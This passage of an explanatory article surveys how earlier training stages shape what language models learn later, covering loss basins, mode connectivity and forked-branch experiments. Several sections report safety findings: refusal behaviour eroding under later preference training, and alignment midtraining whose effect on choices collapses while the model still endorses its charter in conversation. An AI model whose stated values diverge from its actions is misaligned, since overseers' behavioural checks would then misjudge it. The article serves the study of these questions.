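# Whether one fine-tuning stage shapes how a model generalizes from later ones

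## The stages of training and three ways an earlier one can matter

Developers train a large language model in several stages. The first stage uses an enormous body of text and gives the model most of its knowledge. Later, much smaller stages turn it into an assistant that follows instructions, works through problems and declines some requests. Each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced, so an early stage can in principle affect everything after it. Researchers call training path dependent when the final model depends on the order or history of training, even though the last stage is identical.

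An early stage might only add a behavior, which later training keeps or erases. Or it might also change what the model learns from later data. The difference matters for safety because developers, and people who download open models, routinely continue training models that have already had safety training.

### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A language model is a function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training data. For next-token prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text, so confident wrong guesses raise it the most.

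Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise with a slight increase in each parameter, and moves every parameter a little the other way:

new θ = θ − η × (gradient of the loss at θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Since the gradient depends on the current θ, two models with different parameters can receive different updates from the same example. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that even swapping the order of two small updates changes the resulting weights, though this effect fades with further training.

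A model's generalization is how it behaves on inputs outside its training data. The loss constrains the model only on the training data, so many parameter settings can fit that data equally well but give different outputs on all other inputs. The setting that training reaches can therefore depend on factors other than the loss, including the parameters it started from.

### What each stage changes

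*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the parameters the previous phase produced. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an unusually well-documented example of the typical order, because its makers released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) from every stage.

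Pretraining comes first. In *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), this is next-token training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, from sources that include crawled web text and academic PDFs. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The model then trains on a further 50 to 100 billion tokens of long documents so that it can handle long inputs. It learns to be an assistant only after these stages, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the stages through long-document training took about 47 days, and the later stages took about nine.

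Midtraining has no standard definition. Here it means continued training on document-style text after the main pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. In practice, the boundary between midtraining and assistant training is not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues included some instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining, and midtraining for K2-Horizon, another open model family, included records of AI agents at work in the model's own chat format. This overlap affects how to interpret the experiments, because much of the best evidence comes from varying midtraining or the end of pretraining, and less comes from varying fine-tuning in the narrow sense.

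SFT keeps the same kind of loss as pretraining but changes the text. The model now sees example prompts with good responses and learns to imitate the responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to one prompt x, a preferred one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model as it entered the stage, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far π may move from π₀. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the worse one, with both measured against the frozen copy. So the previous stage enters DPO twice, as the starting point and as the yardstick.

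In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a checker or a second model scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. One common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer credit equal to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in the group fails with the same score, none receives credit. Because the model produces its own training text, an earlier stage partly determines which answers reinforcement learning can reinforce.

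This order is common but not fixed. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and did SFT last. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) kept the sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning but added a final stage of on-policy distillation. In that stage, the model writes answers and teacher models supply a training signal for each token.

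Learning rates also fall as training proceeds. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents a pipeline for a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in which the peak learning rate is about 7 × 10⁻⁵ in midtraining, 3 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning, roughly 150 times lower than in midtraining. Lower learning rates make it more plausible that late stages change the model little, although the number of steps and the size of the gradients also matter.

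### Retention, response and generalization

People who say that early training "matters" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Retention is the claim that a behavior or skill from the first stage survives the later ones. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares pairs of models trained on web text, then text about music, then general instruction tasks. The models in each pair differed only in whether the first stage, pretraining, had also included some of the music text. They did about equally well on music after the second stage, but after the third, the model with early exposure had often kept much more of that ability.

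Response means that the same later training changes two models by different amounts. The early stage need not have taught the skill in question. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a small Qwen3 model for reinforcement learning either by SFT on a larger model's solutions or by on-policy distillation from the same larger model. Both methods gave similar accuracy on mathematics and science questions, but after 260 steps of the same reinforcement learning, the distilled versions reached 38.5% to 43.1% and the SFT versions 33.4% to 36.8%. This result is especially relevant because the researchers varied a fine-tuning stage.

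The third claim is that two models can fit the same later data equally well but generalize differently to new inputs. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), models chose which ship to send on a trading run. One model's midtraining documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another's described dispatchers who maximize profit. Both models were then fine-tuned on the same 8,192 examples, in all of which following the charter and maximizing profit lead to the same choice. On new cases where they lead to different choices, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the more profitable ship 92% of the time.

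That influence was fragile. When the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive, the first model's rate of following the charter fell to 13% and the second's rate of taking the profit fell to 46%. Yet the charter-trained model could still recite the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Testing only for retention would therefore not have shown that the midtraining had lost most of its effect on the model's choices.

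### Forking one model and matching the branches

To separate these claims, an experimenter needs models that differ in only one training stage. The cleanest design is to copy a single checkpoint and give each copy a different version of that stage. All the copies then go through identical training. At some point the experimenter checks that the copies behave alike, applies one more identical stage, and measures how much their behavior then differs.

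Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, did this with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which they forked after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each of the six branches was trained on 500 million more tokens from a single source, such as generic web text, mathematics, or text in which harmful scenarios and unsafe drafts come with critiques. All six then went through the same SFT, which included examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. After SFT, the branches were within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal and general capability. They then went through the same DPO on ordinary preference data.

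A branch may finish DPO with a high refusal rate because it started with one or because DPO reduced it less. To separate these, Lu and colleagues measured refusal erosion, the refusal rate before DPO minus the rate after it. Averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text branch and 24.0 in the safety-text branch. The safety-text branch had not refused more before DPO, so a higher starting rate cannot explain the gap, and the last window of pretraining must have changed how the model responded to DPO.

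Each part of the design rules out another explanation for the gap between branches. Because the branches fork from the same checkpoint, they share the same initial random weights and earlier data. Equal token budgets ensure that no branch gets more training than another. Repeating the runs with three random seeds shows whether the gap is larger than the random variation between runs.

When the branches must match depends on the claim. A test of response needs branches that behave alike before the shared stage. A test of generalization needs branches that fit the shared data equally well after that stage, and it compares them on inputs for which the data doesn't determine the output. A test of retention doesn't need matched branches, but it needs a control that never had the early stage. Without one, a skill learned from the later data would look like one retained from the early stage.

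In every version, the branches match only on the tests that somebody ran, so if they diverge later, the cause may be an earlier difference that a better test would have caught. The problem is hardly smaller for a developer deciding whether a checkpoint is ready, because the developer has the same tests and would miss the difference too.

### A model with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how earlier training can matter. It has two weights, w1 and w2, and predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 for an input (x1, x2). The training data consist of one example, the input (1, 1) with target 2, and the loss is the squared error (w1 + w2 − 2)².

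Suppose an earlier stage left one copy of the model at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Both predict 1 on the training input. The gradient is 2(w1 + w2 − 2) in both coordinates, so every step changes the two weights by the same amount and w1 − w2 stays constant. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first copy moves from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0.2), then to (1.32, 0.32), and eventually to (1.5, 0.5). The second copy ends at (0.5, 1.5). Both now predict 2 on the training input, but on the new input (1, −1) the first still predicts 1 and the second still predicts −1.

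*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general rule. In linear regression with fewer examples than weights, if gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it always reaches the one nearest its starting point, whatever the step size. This is because each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so training cannot move the weights in any direction the inputs do not span. The theorem does not apply directly to language models, which are not linear and are mostly trained with optimizers that rescale the step for each parameter.

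No barrier separates the two solutions, since every point on the straight line from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.5) has w1 + w2 = 2 and so has zero loss. The copies end at different points because the data produce no gradient along that line. This differs from a common explanation for lasting effects of early training, which is that it puts a model in a basin, a region of low loss that later updates cannot easily escape. Adding just one more example, the input (1, −1) with target 0, makes both copies end at (1, 1) regardless of where they started. The 164 conflicting examples in the ship experiment had a similar but less complete effect.

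The two copies differ in generalization but not in response, since training moves both by exactly (0.5, 0.5). In a linear model with this loss, two copies that agree on the training inputs always receive the same updates. A difference in response requires weights that interact. For example, in a model that predicts a·b·x, one copy could have a = 1, b = 1 and another a = 4, b = 0.25. Both predict x for every x, so no behavioral test could tell them apart. But after one training step toward the target 2 on the input 1, with a learning rate of 0.01, the first copy's prediction rises by about 0.04 and the second's by about 0.32. With enough small steps both would reach 2, but if the stage stops early, their predictions will differ.

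### High and low path dependence

The alignment researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger use "path dependence" more broadly, to mean how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of its training. At one extreme they describe, the outcome depends strongly on which circuits (working parts inside the network) form early. These circuits vary from run to run, later training never deletes them, and the model's high-level properties stay roughly constant through the late phases. At the other extreme, the model ends up much the same whatever order it learns things in, and late phases often replace early circuits with new ones.

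They are interested in this because they hope to check or influence a model partway through training (at any midpoint, not the midtraining stage in particular). Researchers might have a way to read off a model's goals, or to check that it answers honestly, that works only while the model is still fairly simple. If path dependence is high, a good result at that point probably still holds for the finished model, but if it is low, a late reorganization can invalidate the result without warning. Similarly, some adversarial training halfway through might shape the final model, or it might have only a shallow effect that later training removes. High path dependence also has a drawback, since two labs that follow nearly the same recipe could end up with models that differ in safety.

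Hebbar and Hubinger took no firm position on which extreme is closer to the truth. They also grouped these properties on the hypothesis that they go together, but they did not claim to have proved it, and there is reason to doubt it. Almost every random starting point could lead to the same kind of model even if a small deliberate change to the data led to a different kind. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) finds that models trained from different seeds diverge in their predictions and then, at least if they are large, slowly converge again. This is evidence about chance variation between runs, but it leaves open what deliberately changing a stage would do. The forked experiments are more informative on that question.

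Strong path dependence is not enough to make a midway check reliable. In the study by Lu and colleagues, training history clearly mattered, yet two branches that scored nearly the same on a refusal test after SFT then lost very different amounts of refusal. A midway check also has to measure whatever property of the model determines how it responds to the next stage, and the ordinary behavioral tests in this study did not.

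## Loss basins and how to test whether two models share one

If two models pass the same behavioral tests but respond differently to the same training, their parameters must differ. The common explanation is that early training leaves a model in a basin. In this picture, the loss is the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction per parameter, and training moves the model downhill. A basin is a connected region of the landscape where the loss on a specified dataset stays low.

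The definition of a loss basin includes the dataset because the same parameters can have different losses on different datasets, which gives each dataset its own loss landscape. For example, a model can be in a basin for arithmetic problems but have a high loss on movie reviews.

### Measuring the barrier

Nobody can map a landscape with billions of dimensions, so researchers usually examine a single line through it. They take two models with the same architecture and parameters θ1 and θ2, mix the parameters in various proportions, and measure the loss of each mixture. The loss barrier is

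B = max over a in [0, 1] of { L((1−a)θ1 + aθ2) − [(1−a)L(θ1) + aL(θ2)] }

where L is the loss on the chosen dataset and a is the second model's share of the mixture. The first term is the mixture's loss. The square bracket is the loss it would have if the loss changed evenly from one end of the line to the other. When B is close to zero, the two models are linearly mode connected.

The earlier toy model, which multiplies its input by two weights, here u and v, is small enough to test by hand. Its copies with (u, v) = (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) give the same output for every input. Suppose the dataset is one input, 1, with target 1, and the loss is squared error.

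| Share a of the second copy | Weights (u, v) | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (1.75, 0.81) | 1.42 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 0.63) | 1.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | (3.25, 0.44) | 1.42 | 0.18 |
| 1 | (4, 0.25) | 1 | 0 |

Both endpoint losses are zero, so the barrier is simply the highest loss in the table, 0.32.

The subtraction matters when the endpoint losses differ. If they are 0.20 and 0.40 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.35, the mixture is 0.05 above the interpolated value of 0.30. Some papers, including *BUMP* (2026), subtract the average of the endpoint losses at every point on the line. Here that gives a barrier of at least 0.10 even if the loss rises linearly, because the second model's loss is 0.10 above the average. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses the interpolated version because it matches the definition of a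 convex function, which never rises above the straight line between two of its values. The two versions agree when the endpoints have equal loss.

In practice the researcher also has to choose how many mixtures to measure and how small a rise counts as none. Kwok and colleagues measure 11 evenly spaced points. Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, found that the peak usually lies near the midpoint, and so they measured only there. (A different kind of test adds random noise to one model's weights until its performance falls, which measures how wide its basin is.)

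### Forking one run at different times

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used barriers to find out how early in training a network's final region becomes fixed. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random order of examples and random alterations to the images. They then measured classification error at 30 points on the line between the finished copies and treated a rise of less than 2% as no barrier.

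When the two copies forked at the very start of training, each finished copy was accurate, but the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. Copies that forked late enough stayed connected. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the fork had to come 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it had to come 20% of the way through for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3.

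A later fork also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore trained the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies for the full number of steps after the fork, regardless of when it happened, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. The state of the network at the fork, rather than the remaining training time, therefore explains the result.

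These figures are for test images. On the training images, the ResNet-50 copies were connected only from a later fork, and the Inception-v3 copies were not connected at any fork the researchers tried. So whether two networks share a basin can depend on whether researchers measure error on the training or test images, even when both sets come from the same collection.

Kwok and colleagues isolated the early sensitivity further by removing all randomness from the rest of training. In ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start produced a loss barrier between the trained copies. Small changes made just 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect.

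Both experiments support the idea that an early period determines which region a network ends up in. But the copies differed only in chance events or tiny perturbations, and they kept training on the same task and data. A new training stage uses new data, which can push the parameters consistently in one direction for thousands of steps.

### Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, applied the test across two stages. They took image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick sketches. They also trained networks on the same data from random weights. Two fine-tuned copies of the pretrained model had no barrier between them, and some mixtures of their weights did slightly better than either copy. Two networks trained from scratch had a clear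 barrier between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

The fine-tuned copies were also closer together, but distance alone does not explain the difference in barriers. On clip art, two fine-tuned copies were 178 apart, while two networks trained from scratch were 822 apart. On X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, a much smaller gap, yet there was still a barrier between the networks trained from scratch.

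Neyshabur and colleagues also formally defined a basin more strictly than as a connected region of low loss. Their basin must be convex, so it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Its loss must be nearly constant inside and higher just outside. A long curved valley of low loss can therefore contain several of their basins, even though it is connected. Much of the literature follows the stricter usage, so a claim that two models are "in different basins" often means only that the straight line between them crosses a loss barrier.

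They observed that fine-tuned copies share a basin for particular classifiers, datasets and training settings, but did not prove that this holds in general. Yet Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, cite the finding as "Theorem 1" and deduce that any two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are linearly mode connected. That deduction contradicts a 2023 result by Juneja and colleagues, recounted by Kwok and colleagues, that training noise alone can send fine-tuned copies of a language model into different basins. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) concludes that a shared starting checkpoint does not guarantee a line between two models without a loss barrier, so researchers have to measure each pair.

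Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) ran the most systematic early study of language models, *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5-base, a small text-to-text model, and tested 24 mixtures on the line between each pair's weights. The copies stayed connected when they saw the data in different orders, when they began with different random noise added to the pretrained weights, and when they trained on separate halves of the data for one task, MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The last result rules out memorization of the same examples as the cause of connectivity.

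Adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into an otherwise frozen model, behaved differently. Two adapters that started from different random weights had a large drop in performance between them, even though the model around them was identical. This resembles the result for networks trained from scratch, since an adapter's weights have had no pretraining either.

Qin and colleagues also compared copies fine-tuned on different data. Performance on MNLI fell steadily along the line from a copy trained on MNLI to one trained on ANLI, another dataset for the same task, while performance on ANLI rose. Neither dropped well below both of its endpoint values. When one copy was trained on MNLI and the other on SST-2, a movie-review sentiment dataset, each performed close to random guessing on the other's task, so each was in a basin for its own data but outside the basin for the other's.

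To see how connectivity develops, they pretrained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and fine-tuned pairs of copies from checkpoints along the way. Connectivity on MNLI improved with pretraining. Performance no longer dropped between fully fine-tuned copies after 6,250 pretraining steps, which took about 5% of the computation used to train BERT, an earlier model of similar size. The good regions for different tasks also moved closer together. By 60,000 steps, no mixture of an MNLI copy and an SST-2 copy was poor at both tasks.

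However, more pretraining does not always help fine-tuned copies stay connected. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, slightly perturbing one copy in each pair. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers. When they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter OLMo model on school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints up to 3 trillion tokens into pretraining, longer pretraining could again make the copies less stable. They suspect that a heavily pretrained model fits its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this. Today's models have very long pretraining, so the early rise that Qin and colleagues saw is weak evidence that fine-tuned copies of these models will stay connected.

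### Curved paths and rearranged neurons

A straight line between two models can pass through high loss even when a nearby curved path avoids it. In the toy model, the line from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25) has a barrier of 0.32, but the loss stays at zero if u increases from 1 to 4 while v decreases to keep u·v at 1.

Trained networks often have such routes too. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, trace the discovery to two groups who in 2018 joined independently trained image classifiers by bent or curved paths of low loss. One method uses a curve with a single adjustable point θ:

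(1−a)²θ1 + 2a(1−a)θ + a²θ2

Gradient descent adjusts θ to lower the average loss along the curve, while the two models stay fixed. Qin and colleagues used this method on the adapters that had a large drop along the straight line between them, and found a curve with no significant drop.

A low-loss path between two models may not exist. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in sufficiently narrow networks the zero-loss region can split into separate pieces, and that different optimizers can end in different pieces. In its experiments on small GPT-2 models, though, a path with one trained bend greatly reduced the loss barriers.

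Symmetry is another reason for barriers. Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes

f(x) = v1·max(0, u1·x) + v2·max(0, u2·x)

Consider a network with two ReLU neurons that computes v₁·ReLU(u₁x) + v₂·ReLU(u₂x). With u = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), it outputs x for every x. Swapping the two neurons gives u = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), which computes the same function. Averaging the two settings makes all four weights zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. A layer with n neurons has n! such orderings, and nothing makes two networks trained from different random weights arrive at the same one.

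*Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation* (Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues, 2022) describes how to undo the reordering. If a layer computes σ(Wz + b), where σ is now any nonlinear function, the reordered layer computes σ(PWQᵀz + Pb). P reorders this layer's neurons, and Qᵀ undoes the previous layer's reordering. Entezari and colleagues had conjectured that, with the right reordering, separately trained networks would usually have almost no barrier between them. Ainsworth and colleagues then found reorderings that removed the barrier in several image classifiers.

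Reordering is not enough for transformers, the architecture of modern language models, because they have more ways to compute the same function with different weights. For example, multiplying one matrix in an attention head by any invertible matrix does not change the function if the next matrix cancels the change, much as the toy model can quadruple u and quarter v. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) tested independently pretrained language models from the Pythia family. At one billion parameters, the raw barrier was 4.60, so the worst mixture gave the correct next token about a hundredth of the probability that the original models did, on a geometric average. Matching similar weights left the barrier at 4.75. Training the transformations of both models to lower the loss along the line reduced it to 0.23. The same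 method left a much higher barrier for a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, so hidden symmetry may not explain every case.

These symmetries affect later training differently. If two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, gradient descent makes the same changes to the matching neurons in each, so their outputs stay identical however long both receive the same training. But the rescaled copies (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) respond very differently to the same training step, as the earlier calculation showed. The barrier between two networks is therefore not enough to tell whether they will learn in the same way.

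Symmetry is also less likely to explain a barrier between copies of the same checkpoint, because their neurons start in the same order. Kwok and colleagues found that reordering neurons did not reduce the barriers between their ResNet-20 copies, and concluded that the copies had learned different functions. That inference would be weaker for transformers, because simple matching achieved little in Li and Shen's experiments.

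### Language models after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Recent tests on larger language models mostly find low barriers between models with the same pretraining. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between specialists fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that restricts each weight matrix's update to a few directions. The barrier grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the best training length. The paper attributes the low barrier to LoRA's restriction, which would keep the specialists inside the pretrained basin. A barrier of 0.35 is still not negligible, because if the loss is in the usual natural-log units, it lowers the average probability of the correct token by about 30%.

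Yang and colleagues mixed two released versions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. The direct version averaged 78.4% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, and the reasoning version averaged 88.2%. Mixtures with 30%, 50% and 70% of the reasoning version reached 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9%, so there was no sign of a barrier in accuracy. They attribute this to the similarity of the weights, which have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. But cosine similarity measures only the angle between two sets of weights, not loss. Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between distance and barrier height in fine-tuned language models, so closeness in parameter space is a poor substitute for testing for a barrier directly.

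*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared two ways of training the same Qwen3 model on rewards. GRPO is the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Evolution strategies makes many randomly perturbed copies of the model, scores them, and moves the weights toward the copies that scored better. Each method trained the model on four tasks in turn: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. Evolution strategies moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO, in an almost perpendicular direction. Even so, at each point tested between the two final models, accuracy on the four tasks stayed close to or above the value interpolated from the two models' accuracies. Hoy and colleagues tested only five points, including the ends, and measured accuracy, which can stay flat while the loss rises.

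The models in these three comparisons differ in their later training, so the results are evidence that late updates often leave models in a common region, as the basin account predicts. They do not show that different early stages put models in different regions. An experimenter could test that by taking forked branches like those of Lu and colleagues and measuring the barriers between them on data from the shared later stage.

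### Behavior within a basin and routes around a barrier

Models in the same basin can still behave differently on data they weren't trained on. After training on the four tasks, Hoy and colleagues' two models had similar accuracy on those tasks, but on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the GRPO model scored 78.3% and the evolution-strategies model 73.8%, compared with 77.5% for the original model. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks with no loss barrier between them can have different internal representations.

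The two copies of the linear model in the previous section generalized differently even though there was no barrier between them on their training data. They are an extreme case because the squared error of a linear model is always convex, so no dataset would produce a barrier between them.

A barrier also doesn't necessarily confine later training. Each update follows the gradient of the current stage's loss, so a barrier in an earlier stage's loss has no effect on it unless the new data include some of the old. Suppose we now train the toy model at (1, 1) to output 2 on the input 1. It moves to about (1.41, 1.41), where its loss on the old target is 1, three times the height of the barrier between the original copies.

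Even then, gradient descent does not have to follow the straight line on which researchers measure the barrier. Yao and colleagues built a path between two independently trained image generators. They moved some of the first model's layers a short way toward the second model, retrained until the loss was low again, and repeated. The first model came close to the second while its training loss stayed low. Ordinary training might never take that route, because the researchers supplied the push toward the second model.

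## Fine-tuned models that fit the same data but generalize differently

A loss barrier between two fine-tuned models matters mainly if the models behave differently on new inputs. Two studies of small classifiers, one on text and one on images, found that models separated by a barrier often rely on different rules.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared many fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, an early language model with about 110 million parameters. This is the result on diverging language models that Kwok and colleagues recounted. Another team had already fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 more on QQP, where it judges whether two Quora questions are duplicates, and 48 on CoLA, where it judges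 whether a sentence is acceptable English. The copies for each task differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and, for MNLI and QQP, the starting weights of the classification head, a new layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words, because this is often true. The HANS test set consists of sentence pairs that expose shortcuts like this. For example, "the dog scared the cat" does not imply "the cat scared the dog", though both use the same words. Random guessing would be right on half of such pairs, while a model that only checked for shared words would be wrong on all of them.

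To group the copies, the researchers mixed the weights of every pair in steps of one tenth and measured each mixture's loss on 512 ordinary examples of the task. They then computed the convexity gap, which is the largest loss barrier on any segment of the line between two models. The usual barrier is measured only between the two models themselves, so it can miss a bump between two dips. For example, if the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the usual barrier is zero because the loss never rises above the endpoints. The convexity gap is 0.2 because the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and falls back to 0.1 on the middle segment. A clustering algorithm put copies with small gaps between them in the same group.

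MNLI and QQP each produced two groups. On CoLA, a single copy accounted for all the large gaps and formed its own group. The table gives each group's average score.

| Task | Test data | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary pairs (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS pairs with shared words (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary questions (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
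| QQP | Questions with reordered words (F1 score) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Sentences from familiar sources (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from new sources (correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI result is the most convincing. The two groups are half a percentage point apart on ordinary pairs but 20 points apart on HANS, where all 12 copies in the smaller group scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's average. The QQP result is weaker evidence because the groups differ more on ordinary questions (7 of the larger group's standard deviations) than on reordered ones (2.4), so the smaller group may simply have learned the task less well. The CoLA result rests on one copy, which did better than the rest on new sources.

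Among the copies fine-tuned on MNLI, the larger group still does worse than a coin flip, so even there the split is not between a shortcut and real inference. The larger group does worse than the smaller one on another part of HANS, which tests inferences from a sentence to one of its clauses. Its copies are more likely to accept, wrongly, that "If the bus is late, Anna walks" implies "the bus is late". Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group uses sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered set of words.

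They also grouped the QQP copies at three points during fine-tuning. Some copies near the boundary drifted toward the larger group, while copies near the center of either group moved closer to that center. They concluded that basins trap training runs. But they also found a bent path between MNLI copies from different groups along which the loss on ordinary data stayed nearly constant, so neither group is completely surrounded by high loss. A loss barrier on the straight line between two copies is good evidence that they use different strategies, but it may not be what keeps them in separate groups. Plain distance between the weights also predicted behavior on HANS well.

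Part of the divergence seems to have started in the new classification head. When the researchers trained the head with the rest of BERT frozen, then fine-tuned the whole model, the gaps shrank and the clear groups disappeared. Training a head on fixed features is a convex problem, so every run should reach about the same head before the other weights change.

### Image classifiers with a planted cue

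BERT's shortcuts were unintended. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) planted a shortcut on purpose and tested whether further training would remove it. They added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and positioned it according to the type of object in the picture. A network can classify the picture by recognizing the object or, more easily, by locating the box. They made a similar dataset from CIFAR-100, which has 100 object types, and a third by joining each photograph to a picture of clothing that indicates the photograph's class.

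They changed one part of the image at a time to find out what a network relies on. Moving the box to a random place worsens the performance of a network that uses the box. Replacing the photograph but keeping the box worsens the performance of a network that uses the object. They call two networks mechanistically similar if they are unaffected by the same changes.

They first trained some networks on images with boxes and others on images without them. They found a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between a network that used the box and one that ignored it, even after reordering the neurons to match. They found no barrier along a curved path with one adjustable point.

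Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained networks have a barrier between them that no symmetry explains, they must use different mechanisms. Their proof covers only a network with one hidden layer and artificial data, and it establishes something closer to the converse, that networks relying on features of different complexity cannot be linearly connected. A missing barrier also does not prove that two networks share a mechanism. The two-weight model is a counterexample, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models.

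### Why small steps left the cue in place

Next they took networks that had trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original, as measured on images with boxes, and it still followed the box when one was present. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network no longer relied on the box.

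The clean data probably explain much of this. Relying on boxes doesn't raise the loss on images without boxes, so the loss can fall as the network gets better at recognizing objects, with little change to the weights that detect boxes. Large steps change weights more indiscriminately, including ones that the clean data would otherwise have barely changed. They also damage useful features, and Lubana and colleagues warn that fine-tuning then needs about as much data as training from scratch.

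Fine-tuning with a small learning rate did change the mechanism in one case. When the box had predicted the label perfectly in the first stage, the network had learned nothing useful about the objects. Its old method was useless on clean images, so it had to learn a new one whatever the learning rate.

### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Removing the cue without losing the useful features requires some other source of pressure. Lubana and colleagues proposed connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which minimizes a sum of three terms:

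loss on clean images + |1 − L(mix)| + (1/K) × Σ ‖r(cue) − r(clean)‖²

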